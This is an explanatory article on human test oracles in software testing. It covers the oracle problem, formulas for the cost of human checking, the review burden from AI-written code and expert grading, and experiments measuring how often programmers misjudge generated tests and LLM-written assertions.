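# Human oracles: the cost and reliability of people judging whether outputs are correct

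## What is a human oracle, and when is one needed?

In software testing, a human oracle is a person who decides whether a program's output is correct. Testers need one when they cannot determine this from a document, a reference program or an automatic check.

A programmer writes a function `sum` that should add two numbers, but a mistake makes `sum(5,3)` return 0. The programmer then runs a test generator, a tool that picks inputs, runs the code on them and writes tests from the results. The tool calls `sum(5,3)`, gets 0, and writes an assertion (a statement of what should be true at some point in a program) that `sum(5,3)` equals 0. The test passes until someone fixes the function, and then it fails. Only someone who knows what `sum` should do can tell that the assertion is wrong.

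The research literature has similar cases. In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), a calculator has a faulty `add` function, and the generator produces an assertion that 10 plus 8 is 2. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Micskei, 2021) has a less obvious example, a function that should total a given number of elements in a list but whose loop stops one element early. For the first four elements of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 it returns 15 instead of 22, but for zero elements it correctly returns 0. The generator turns both results into assertions of the same form, so a reader can't tell from their appearance which one contains the fault. Honfi and Micskei (2017) conclude in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* that because a tool working from the code alone records observed behaviour, its user has to validate every assertion to find out whether that behaviour was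 also expected.

A large language model can read names and comments, so it often writes 8, the value that the name `sum` implies. But *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-written tests also tended to capture what the program did. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests inherited the faults, and fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% on benchmarks of single functions.

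### Tests, oracles and the oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the field, describes testing a system as stimulating it and observing its response. A test oracle is any procedure, person or document that decides whether the response is correct. The survey formally defines it as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and responses to true or false. Because the function is partial, the definition allows for an oracle that has no verdict on some inputs, as may happen when the oracle is a person.

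William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Michael Bolton, a tester who writes on the site DevelopSense, quotes Howden's fuller 1981 definition of an oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, which may consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design. The definition doesn't list people, although a person has to do the hand calculations.

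The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It hardly arises for `sum`, but Elaine Weyuker argued in a 1980 paper on what she called non-testable programs that `sum` is the exception. People write some programs to find an answer that nobody has. For other programs, people could work out the right answer in principle, but doing so would take too much effort. In both situations, Weyuker said, testers fall back on partial oracles: they can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Kaner illustrates this with a multiplication in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000. The same person would accept 4.3, though the product is about 4.02.

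### Where else a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the kind of oracle available.

The largest group, 317 publications, concerns *specified* oracles, which judge a program against a formal description of what it should do. For a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed), a specification might require that adding an item and then removing it restores the original stack, unless the stack was already full. A machine can check this on any number of inputs. But someone has to write the specification, and Barr and colleagues note that specifications, where they exist, quickly go out of date.

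*Derived* oracles, covered in 245 publications, get their information from other sources, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or a second program that another team wrote independently. Some use a metamorphic relation, which is a relation between the results of several runs. If a program computes eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, which a tester can check without knowing either value. These oracles take little effort to use, but they miss some errors. For example, a `sum` function that returned 0 for every input would still satisfy the relation that `sum(a,b)` equals `sum(b,a)`.

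The test generator in the opening example also used a derived oracle, the regression oracle, which takes the current version's behaviour as the standard for later versions. It is good at catching future breakage, but it cannot catch a fault that is already there because it treats the faulty behaviour as correct. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this limitation the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. *TOGA* (2021) gives an example with a faulty `pop` method, where the generated test asserts that the stack still contains something when it should be empty.

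*Implicit* oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the particular program. They rely on facts that hold for nearly all software, such as that a crash or a buffer overflow is an error. Anyone who sees a crash can therefore call it a fault without further information, apart from odd cases such as a system built to provoke crashes. General rules about software are not enough to identify a wrong number. If `sum` returns 0, the result is right for 5 and −5 but wrong for 5 and 3, and recognising the error requires knowing what the function is meant to do.

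That leaves 56 publications on what to do when there is no automatic oracle and a human tester has to verify the behaviour. The situation is more common than this number suggests. Barr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that for many systems, and for most testing as industry then practised it, testers had neither formal specifications nor automatic partial oracles. The other kinds of oracle also need human work. Honfi and Micskei point out that when a new version fails a test from the old one, someone still has to check whether the cause is a fault or a new feature.

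Language models have since become a source of verdicts that the survey did not include. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and sorted them by what would justify a verdict. Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification. One of the seven possible justifications is the model's own knowledge, which leaves a person who doubts the verdict with little to check it against. Writing a specification moves the human judgment from the output to the specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, which is about code that AI systems write, observes that a generated specification can be wrong and that the only oracle for it is the user.

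### Missed faults and false alarms

To say that an oracle is wrong one needs something to compare it with. Barr and colleagues call this the ground truth, written *G*: an imaginary oracle that has a verdict on everything and is always right. Except in trivial cases nobody has access to it, but it makes two definitions possible. For an actual oracle *D* and a test activity *a*,

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever it accepts is right.
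- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is right, it accepts.

An oracle that is not sound accepts some wrong outputs and so misses faults, while one that is not complete rejects some correct outputs and so raises false alarms. Either property is easy to get alone, because a judge who approves everything is complete and a judge who rejects everything is sound. Neither judge is useful, since their verdicts don't depend on the output.

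Mughal and Bilal use a leap-year function as their running example. An oracle for it might assert that any year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. If the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year, this oracle misses the fault, because 1900 is divisible by 4. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, illustrate a false alarm with an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects a program's 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the job. They think most oracles in practice aim for completeness and few are sound, because an oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs will miss faults in the rest.

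These terms are easy to confuse because papers define them differently. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject valid programs, which is completeness in the sense above. Harman and colleagues call a missed fault a "false negative" because they count a failing test as the positive result.

People do not always give the same verdict on the same output, so the survey's probabilistic oracle describes them better. It assigns each output a probability of acceptance between 0 and 1. The oracle is sound if a probability clearly above one half implies that the output is correct, and complete if a correct output implies such a probability. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle with this margin above one half can give any desired level of confidence if it is sampled often enough. This holds for independent samples, which asking the same person the same question ten times does not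 provide.

### Judging, checking and writing

A person can act as the oracle at three points. When the program returns 0 for `sum(5,3)`, someone has to *judge the output*. When a tool proposes the assertion that `sum(5,3)` equals 0, someone has to *check the assertion* and keep or delete it. When there is no proposal yet, someone has to *write the expected result*, 8. Barr and colleagues divide the effort slightly differently, into writing oracles and evaluating outcomes, and both count towards human oracle cost.

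Writing the expected output takes the most knowledge, because the person must produce the answer. This is nearly impossible for what Weyuker calls non-testable programs. Judging an output can take less knowledge, as in the 7,000,000 example.

Checking an assertion is awkward in its own way because the test passes, so the person has to look for fault in a result that the computer displays as a success. Honfi and Micskei say that this is simple for trivial errors but can be rather complex when the program departs only slightly from its intended behaviour. Harman and colleagues give an example of such a slight departure. A product record should start with an empty list of suppliers, and a proposed test asserts `not locs`, where `locs` is that list. In Python, the expression is true for an empty list but also for `None`, which stands for no list at all. If the code already produces `None` by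 mistake, the test passes. The engineer who reviews it needs to know what the record should contain and to remember this quirk of `not`.

At Meta, Harman and colleagues developed tools in which language models propose tests and engineers decide whether each test should pass on the current code. With one tool, TestGen-LLM, the engineer must also estimate whether the test would catch a future fault. A later tool, ACH, removes the need for this estimate by supplying a fault that the test catches. With both tools, the engineer must still judge whether the code's current behaviour is right.

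Other tools ask the user more directly. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, takes a request such as "find the shared elements from two lists" and looks for inputs on which its candidate programs produce different outputs. It then asks the user whether the output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2,2]. The user can reply yes, no or undefined. A no means that repeated elements should appear only once.

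The jobs also differ in how long a mistake lasts. A wrong verdict on a single output affects only that output, but an assertion that someone has written or approved runs again every time the code changes. If the assertion is wrong, it will pass while the fault remains and fail when someone fixes it.

### Does the verdict define correctness or estimate it?

All this assumes a ground truth against which the human verdict can be right or wrong. Barr and colleagues write that one could argue philosophically that human oracles are themselves sound and complete, in which case "correctness becomes a subjective human assessment". They do not argue for this view at length, but their definitions allow it.

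Lahiri considers a request to remove duplicates from the list [1,2,3,2,4]. It may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives [1,3,4]. Which program is correct depends on what the user wanted, and the user has the final say on that.

Kaner calls it a myth that any oracle can determine whether a program passed a test. He considers an oracle a useful but sometimes misleading heuristic that helps the tester decide. The argument comes from Doug Hoffman, who pointed out in 1998 that no one can fully specify the state of a machine before and after a test, so every comparison leaves something out. A program that takes ten hours to answer 4 to 2 + 2 has matched its expected output but is plainly broken. Kaner concedes that most people testing by hand would notice the delay, while an automatic check would not. The example therefore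 partly supports using human judges, who consider things that nobody thought to write down. But they cannot observe everything either, since the same program might corrupt memory or delete a file while showing only a 4 on the screen.

Bolton goes further and drops correctness from the definition, because an output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and the model may be out of date or the expert may have forgotten something. An oracle is then a means of recognising a problem, which can be a person's opinion or even a feeling. A person who judges an output wrong can therefore refute the belief that the program works, but their approval doesn't prove it.

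Harman and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle that gives the one right verdict. They trace this objection to a 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on the social side of proofs and programs, which Dijkstra had attacked as a "political pamphlet". Software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and one user's may contradict another's. If the engineers disagree, there may be no ground truth. Harman and colleagues still assume agreement for the sake of their definitions, and suggest leaving the decision to whoever wrote the code change, though that person could still be wrong.

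The positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what a person wants from their judgment of a particular output. The user who asked for duplicates to be removed has real authority over what they want. But a programmer who wants addition and approves 0 as the output for 5 and 3 has made a mistake by their own standard, and would probably admit it on a second look.

Experiments can measure mistakes of that second kind because researchers can fix the intended behaviour in advance. Honfi and Micskei planted three faults in each of two open-source projects and gave participants comments describing what the methods should do, so they could score each verdict against a known answer. When competent people disagree about what an output should be, there is no error rate to measure until somebody decides whose wishes count.

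## What does it cost to have people check outputs?

Most of the cost of a human oracle is working time. Barr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of work, writing oracles and evaluating outcomes, and people must repeat the second for each new output.

The effort of checking outputs depends partly on how many there are and how long each test is. A tool that calls a program's methods at random soon produces long sequences of calls. Many of the calls contribute nothing to the purpose of the test, but the reader doesn't know which ones to skip.

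The qualitative side is how hard each test is to understand. If a test uses an order for two umbrellas at £10 each, the tester can easily see that the total should be £20. If the order is for −2,147 units of an item called `xK#q7`, the tester first has to work out whether the shop should accept it. Barr and colleagues observe that generated inputs tend to differ from what real users enter, and that arbitrary inputs take longer to check.

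### A formula for the cost

Both sides fit into one formula. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *u* the average time to understand one and *d* the time to decide on it. Let *R* be the number of outputs that the judge rejects and *i* the time it takes to investigate a rejection. Then

cost = *N* × (*u* + *d*) + *R* × *i*

Dropping tests reduces *N*, and making them shorter or more readable reduces *u*.

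Reading 300 generated tests takes ten hours at two minutes each, roughly the average in Honfi and Micskei's experiment. A team that regenerates the tests for every release spends those ten hours each time, unless someone matches the new tests to the ones a colleague has already approved.

The second term can be larger than the first. After a rejection someone has to find out whether the program is wrong or the judge is, which may mean reading the code or asking whoever wrote it. Suppose, to pick round numbers, that 30 of the 300 outputs are wrong. The judge catches 21 of them but also rejects 54 of the 270 correct ones. At ten minutes each, the 75 rejections take twelve and a half hours, and nine of those hours go on false alarms. In general,

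*R* = *N* × [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

where *p* is the prevalence (the share of outputs that are wrong), *h* the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. If the judge stays the same while the program improves, *p* falls and false alarms take up a growing share of the investigating.

The formula leaves out the nine faults that the judge missed. They cost nothing at this stage, but somebody will have to deal with them later.

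### Manual effort in industrial testing

*SmartUnit* (2018), a study of test generation for embedded software, reports from a survey of companies that a trained engineer writes test cases for five to eight functions a day, or one every 60 to 96 minutes over an eight-hour day. The tool in the study took 24 person-months to build. In that time, one engineer working at about 160 functions a month could have written tests for 3,840 functions by hand. This comparison is fair for runtime errors, which a tool can detect alone. If the program's values also need to be checked, a person has to do it, and that time must be added to the tool's total.

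Tests of a whole system take more work. *On Introducing Automatic Test Case Generation in Practice* (Brunetto, Denaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent introducing a test generator at a medium-sized company, for an application that manages orders, invoices and the like. The company's testers had a plan with 350 things to test and 408 checks, such as whether the new-invoice button opens a form with every field empty. Detecting crashes would have covered few of these checks, and the company had no formal specification. So the researchers left the judging to people and made the tool report what each test changed on the screen and in the database.

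A tester could settle 310 of the 408 checks by reading the reports. For the other 98, the tester had to run the test again and look at the result. In 53 of those, the report lacked the relevant data, such as the contents of a table or the colour of a button. In the remaining 45, the result was somewhere else, such as in an email that the program should have sent.

Brunetto and colleagues count checks rather than hours, so we don't know how much time this saved. They explain that system-level oracles are cumbersome to write because the tester must either click through a long series of screens to reach the result or write complicated expressions that refer to items on the screen. Changing a record in this application took between 8 and 38 steps. They also warn that having to replay every generated test to see what it covered would remove almost all the benefit of generating tests. But they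 noticed that people in industry become willing to write oracles once a tool has proved useful to them.

Professional testers may work through 408 checks, but ordinary users probably won't. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019) evaluates a tool that asks a person whether a program's outputs are right, and its experiments allow 10, 20 or 30 answers before the person stops. These limits are assumptions about people's patience, which the experiments didn't measure. Even 30 answers would take an hour at two minutes each.

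### Reviewing code that AI systems write

Programmers spent a good deal of time checking one another's work before AI systems wrote much code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier estimates that code review takes 10–15% of developers' time, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. Developers usually review pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague looks at before someone merges them into the shared code.

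The most detailed field data on how AI affects this work come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

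After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests, after adjustment for author, month and size. This time includes waiting, so the time people spent reading could have changed by more or less than 20%. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-authored changes but didn't ask for more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers engaged more, not that authors did more rework. The comparison is only a correlation, because the AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

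The company handled much of the extra load by checking less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. In the formula, *N* per reviewer doubled, and reviewers and their managers responded by cutting the time per output, sometimes to zero. Reverted changes and follow-up fixes did not become more common, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these crude measures would miss slower damage.

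In public GitHub projects, however, the median agent-written pull request merged faster than the median human-written one in every month studied, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Some of that speed may come from skipping review. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them unreviewed, but by February 2026 this had fallen to 13%.

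Researchers also disagree on whether AI-generated code goes through more review rounds than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no difference.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and argue that AI tools shift work from the person who submits a change to the person who reviews it. Writing a change by hand requires understanding it, but someone who generates one can submit it without an explanation or a proper test, which the reviewer then has to supply. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues report from the same survey that 61.1% of respondents require more evidence before they approve an AI-authored change. Respondents also put more weight on running such code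 themselves, and for difficult logic they more often chose to rewrite part of it as a check, so some of the work is done twice.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey at another company that estimated the time in hours. Of the 299 people who answered the question, 55% said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The figure depends on people's memories and suspicions. The survey asked separately how much time respondents' own AI tools saved them, but that answer doesn't include the hours their colleagues lost.

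Industry figures are less consistent. In the survey behind LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% said that reviews take longer with AI, 24% reported time savings and 47% saw no change. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) quotes data from the vendor Faros AI, in which median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani cautions that Faros sells products in this market. The 441.5% also measures something different from the 20% above, because a growing queue delays every pull request in it, including those that people wrote. The 20% is the better guide to the extra time that an AI-authored change itself takes.

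### Grading AI work

Laboratories also pay experts to judge what their models produce. For the benchmark GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, each based on real work by an experienced professional. Graders from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. At the median US wage for each occupation, that time is worth $361 and $86 respectively. These amounts are not what OpenAI paid, and Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages probably understate what people this experienced cost.

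Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes at least about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person. At median wages, grading one model costs roughly $90,000 to $170,000, depending on whether a comparison takes one hour or 109 minutes. They evaluated seven models and list the cost of expert graders among the benchmark's limitations.

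### When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

On these averages, reviewing a piece of work takes 27% as long as doing it. That doesn't yet make it worth asking a model for a draft, because an expert who rejects the draft has spent the reviewing time and still has to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues work out the expected time. Let *H* be the time to do the task by hand, *M* the time the model takes, *V* the time to review its draft and *w* the probability that the draft is good enough. An expert who tries the model once and redoes whatever fails needs

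*M* + *V* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *V*) / *H*. The models took only a few minutes, so the threshold is about 27 or 28%. The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes (*M* + *V*) / *w* on average and saves time above the same threshold. The table applies both formulas to the averages in *GDPval*, counting a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to the human expert's work.

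| Model | Drafts good enough | Minutes with one try | Minutes with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 404 | 404 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 882 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 382 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 317 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 291 |

An expert who tries GPT-4o once per task loses an hour compared with doing the work alone. Retrying until a draft passes wastes much more time, because seven in eight drafts fail and each failure leads to another review of nearly two hours.

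The calculation understates the time the models save, because a draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Many failed drafts also need only a repair. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore treats the published speed-up of 1.12 times for GPT-5 as a lower bound. The upper bound is about 3.6 times, which assumes that every draft needs at most a trivial fix.

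Even a perfect model that answered instantly could not speed up the work by more than 404/109, or about 3.7 times, if someone still reviewed every output at the same speed. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Better models bring users closer to this limit, and checking then takes up most of the time they still spend on the work.

In early 2025, the evaluation organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result Lijo reproduced from METR's public data. That time includes writing prompts and waiting for answers as well as checking. After colleagues had reviewed the changes, developers spent 14.9 minutes on fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 when they could not, but the difference could be chance. The slowdown probably doesn't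 hold for later tools. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though there were only nine of them and METR warned that selection may have affected the result.

All these comparisons measure time only until the work is handed over, so they leave out missed faults. Lijo proposes accounting for these with a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of results that are wrong. In one experiment, consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 increase in wrong answers gives 47 minutes. If correcting a wrong answer later takes longer than that, the consultants with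 GPT-4 needed more time overall.

A reviewer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking altogether. In Lijo's model, when a draft contains an error, a reviewer takes an average of *k* minutes to find it. The error then takes *r* minutes to repair, but if the reviewer misses it, it takes up *c* minutes later. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about *q*/*k*, so it saves about (*q*/*k*) × (*c* − *r*) minutes on average. That is worth the minute only if *q* is greater than *k* / (*c* − *r*). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

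Real searches may not follow this pattern. Few people know *c* for their own work, and they don't know *q* until someone has measured it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, a person would have to check 352 of them thoroughly and find no errors.

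## How often do people misjudge what a program does?

The cost formulas depend on two error rates: the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts and the share of correct outputs that a judge rejects. To measure them, researchers show people tests or assertions already known to be correct or wrong, and count the wrong verdicts. In most of these experiments, people accepted between a quarter and three fifths of the wrong items and typically rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

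### Tests that record a fault

Honfi and Micskei, whose figure of two minutes per test is used in the cost estimate above, ran their experiment in December 2016 with 54 master's students from a software verification course. Thirty-one of the students had worked in industry for at least six months. Thirty of the 54 worked on NBitcoin, a Bitcoin library, and the other 24 on Math.NET Numerics, a mathematics library.

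The researchers planted three faults in each project, all of kinds that programmers often make. In NBitcoin, for example, they replaced a comparison of two amounts with a line that always returned true. In Math.NET, they removed a function's check for requests to choose more items than there are. They ran IntelliTest, a Microsoft tool that generates tests from code, on the faulty versions and selected 15 tests per project, three for each of five methods. Each student saw a test next to the comment describing the method and marked it as OK or wrong. Students could read the whole project and run or debug the tests, and they had about an hour.

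The median misclassification rate was 33% for tests that recorded a fault and 25% for correct tests. Only two of the 54 students got all 15 tests right, one on each project, and no test received the right verdict from everyone.

Students missed an average of 23% of the fault-recording tests in NBitcoin and 40% in Math.NET, while their false alarm rates were similar, at 20% and 23%. The share of missed faults could easily be different in another project, so a single figure such as 33% describes only these two projects and their six faults.

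Some of the false alarms reflect gaps in the documentation as much as mistakes by the students. In one correct NBitcoin test, the code throws an exception, and more students got this test wrong than right. The method's comment didn't mention the exception, although the description of another method it calls implied one. In Math.NET, many students misjudged a test of a calculation involving the factorial of 171. The program returns positive infinity, as it normally does for numbers that large. The documentation says that factorials above 170 overflow but not what the program then returns, and the students probably expected an error.

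More experienced students did not do better. Those with one to two years of work experience rejected 27% of the correct tests, while those with less than six months rejected 16%. This was an exploratory comparison of the two largest groups, so it is weak evidence that experience makes people too suspicious.

A year later the researchers repeated the experiment with 52 more students and two other projects. Micskei reports a median misclassification rate of 20% for all 106 participants, with a range of 14% to 33%. This rate counts both missed faults and false alarms, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 33% or 25%, but it suggests that the first two projects were not unusually easy.

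These errors also matter when evaluating test generators. Researchers usually count a fault as found if a generated test passes on the faulty program and fails on a corrected one. A user has no corrected program and must recognise the fault by reading the test. If ten faults each show up in one test and users miss the fault in a third of those tests, they will notice six or seven faults.

### Assertions that should hold on every run

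Each of those tests concerned a single input. Other tools propose assertions about every possible run. These are harder to judge because, although one counterexample is enough to refute an assertion, a person can confirm it only by thinking through all the cases.

Daikon, a tool of this kind, monitors a program as it runs and lists the relations that held every time, which it calls invariants. One of its subjects was a stack whose `top` method returns the top item, or the special value `null` if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred from the runs it observed that `top` returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is plausible but false, because a user can put a `null` on the stack, and then `top` returns `null` although the stack isn't empty.

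Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, asked 30 students (11 graduates and 19 undergraduates) at two South Korean universities to judge such invariants. Each student received a printout of one small Java class (a stack, a matrix or a polynomial) with between 84 and 127 invariants to mark as correct or incorrect, and had about half a minute per invariant. The students were to assume that the program was correct, so they only had to decide whether each invariant always held for it.

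Students on average accepted 26% to 59% of the incorrect invariants and rejected 9% to 32% of the correct ones, depending on the class and the university. At both universities they did significantly worse on the incorrect invariants. The researchers had expected this, because someone who can't think of a counterexample will probably accept the invariant. They were more surprised that students rejected correct invariants, since those students must have believed in a counterexample that didn't exist.

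Students varied widely in how well they spotted incorrect invariants. Among the undergraduates who worked on the polynomial class, one caught 7% of them and another caught 86%. Grades, years of programming and the students' confidence in their understanding did not predict who would do well. The researchers also could not attribute the errors to a particular type of invariant, because most of the troublesome invariants misled only some students.

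An earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst concluded that removing Daikon's incorrect invariants was usually easy. But its participants had a checking tool that pointed out problems, and the study did not measure how many of their verdicts were right.

In the Korean experiment, Staats and colleagues could not prove that the invariants they counted as correct really were. They tried to break each one with 100,000 generated tests and a further 24 hours of random testing, and three of the researchers then looked for counterexamples by hand. The false-alarm figures may therefore include students who were right to reject an invariant because of a rare case that these checks missed.

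Half a minute is also very little time. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reused the same three classes but gave each participant 30 or 45 minutes for six assertions, or at least five minutes per assertion. The participants were 33 master's students and six professional developers.

The question was harder, however. Participants had to choose one of four answers for each assertion:

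- It can fail although the program is behaving correctly, so it can raise a false alarm.
- It can pass although the program has gone wrong, so it can miss a fault.
- It has neither deficiency.
- I don't know.

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and an assertion checks that the result is at least as large as both. This assertion can miss a fault, because it would accept a result of 1 for the inputs −1 and −110.

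Participants gave 234 answers, of which 67 (29%) were right, 49% were wrong and 22% were "I don't know". Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time if choosing among the three verdicts, or a quarter of the time if "I don't know" were also an option. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers, for a fairer comparison with guessing, the students got 50 of 156 right (32%), about what guessing would give. The professionals got 17 of 26 right (65%). Four of the nine assertions in the experiment could miss faults, so anyone who answered "can miss faults" every time would have scored about 45%, well above the actual average of 29%.

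The score is low partly because participants had to name the deficiency. In 28% of the cases where an assertion could raise a false alarm, they noticed that something was wrong but said that the assertion could miss a fault. Participants recognised that 46% of the deficient assertions had a deficiency, whether or not they named the right one, judged 30% to have none and were unsure about the rest. They also reported a deficiency in 39% of the assertions that had none.

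Participants hardly agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.049. A shared misunderstanding of the instructions is therefore unlikely, because it would tend to produce the same wrong answers.

More time made no visible difference, as students got 25% right in the 30-minute session and 26% in the 45-minute one. The main weakness is the small amount of material. Jahangirova and colleagues selected nine assertions, favouring those about what a particular method does over trivial ones, and the six professionals gave 36 answers in total. The researchers determined the right answers with OASIs, their own tool for finding deficient assertions, and examined an assertion by hand if the tool found nothing wrong.

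### Assertions written by language models

Language models now write many of the assertions that people have to check. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on how well people check them in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, through universities and software companies in the United States.

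The researchers took 26 functions from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems that OpenAI published for testing models. They chose functions for which older OpenAI models had written both a correct and an incorrect postcondition, an assertion about what must be true when the function finishes. They left out assertions that were trivial or very long. Each participant judged ten assertions in an online survey, about half of them incorrect. For each one, the participant read the function and its description, assumed the function was right, and decided whether the assertion described it correctly. Participants also rated how completely the assertion covered the function's behaviour and how confident they were.

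They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about what random guessing would achieve. They gave about 2.8 right verdicts for every wrong one on correct assertions and just under one on incorrect assertions, so the odds of a right verdict were nearly three times as high for correct assertions.

The largest gap was for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list but does not remove repeats. If the lists are [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1,1] and fails. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. The pattern reversed for a function that matches parentheses,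 where 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one. Participants were therefore not simply approving whatever the model wrote.

Confidence did not predict whether a verdict was right. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether the verdict was right or wrong. A team that asks for a second reader only when the first is unsure would therefore miss many of the errors. The students who judged generated tests for Honfi and Micskei were less confident, and their ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale.

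Kaufman, Murali and colleagues had designed the experiment mainly to find out whether comments help. Each participant saw some assertions without a comment and others with a comment of one of four kinds:

- An *exact* comment says what the assertion says.
- An *over-specified* comment adds a condition that the assertion doesn't contain.
- An *under-specified* comment leaves out a condition.
- An *incorrect* comment does both.

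An under-specified comment for the list function might state that the result is sorted and that its elements occur in both lists, but omit that each element appears only once.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that comments would make people more accurate. They found no significant improvement over having no comment, even when the comment was exact. Reading took about 115 seconds with an exact comment and 94 seconds without a comment.

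Under-specified comments seem to have lowered participants' accuracy, which was 54.3% with such a comment and 62.7% with none. The researchers describe this difference as anecdotal, but accuracy with under-specified comments was also significantly lower than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Confidence rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one (p = 0.005). The study made several comparisons without adjusting for their number, so a p-value of 0.037 is only modest evidence. The evidence for a difference between correct and incorrect assertions is much stronger (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned to study that difference and noticed it during the analysis.

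Participants' ratings of an assertion's completeness correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many faults it could detect. Years of experience, skill in Python and practice with language models did not predict accuracy.

In a follow-up, ten other programmers judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. They got 39 of 50 right, although three of every five assertions were incorrect and the researchers had deliberately included the functions with the largest gaps. Explaining each step to someone may have made them more careful. When they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

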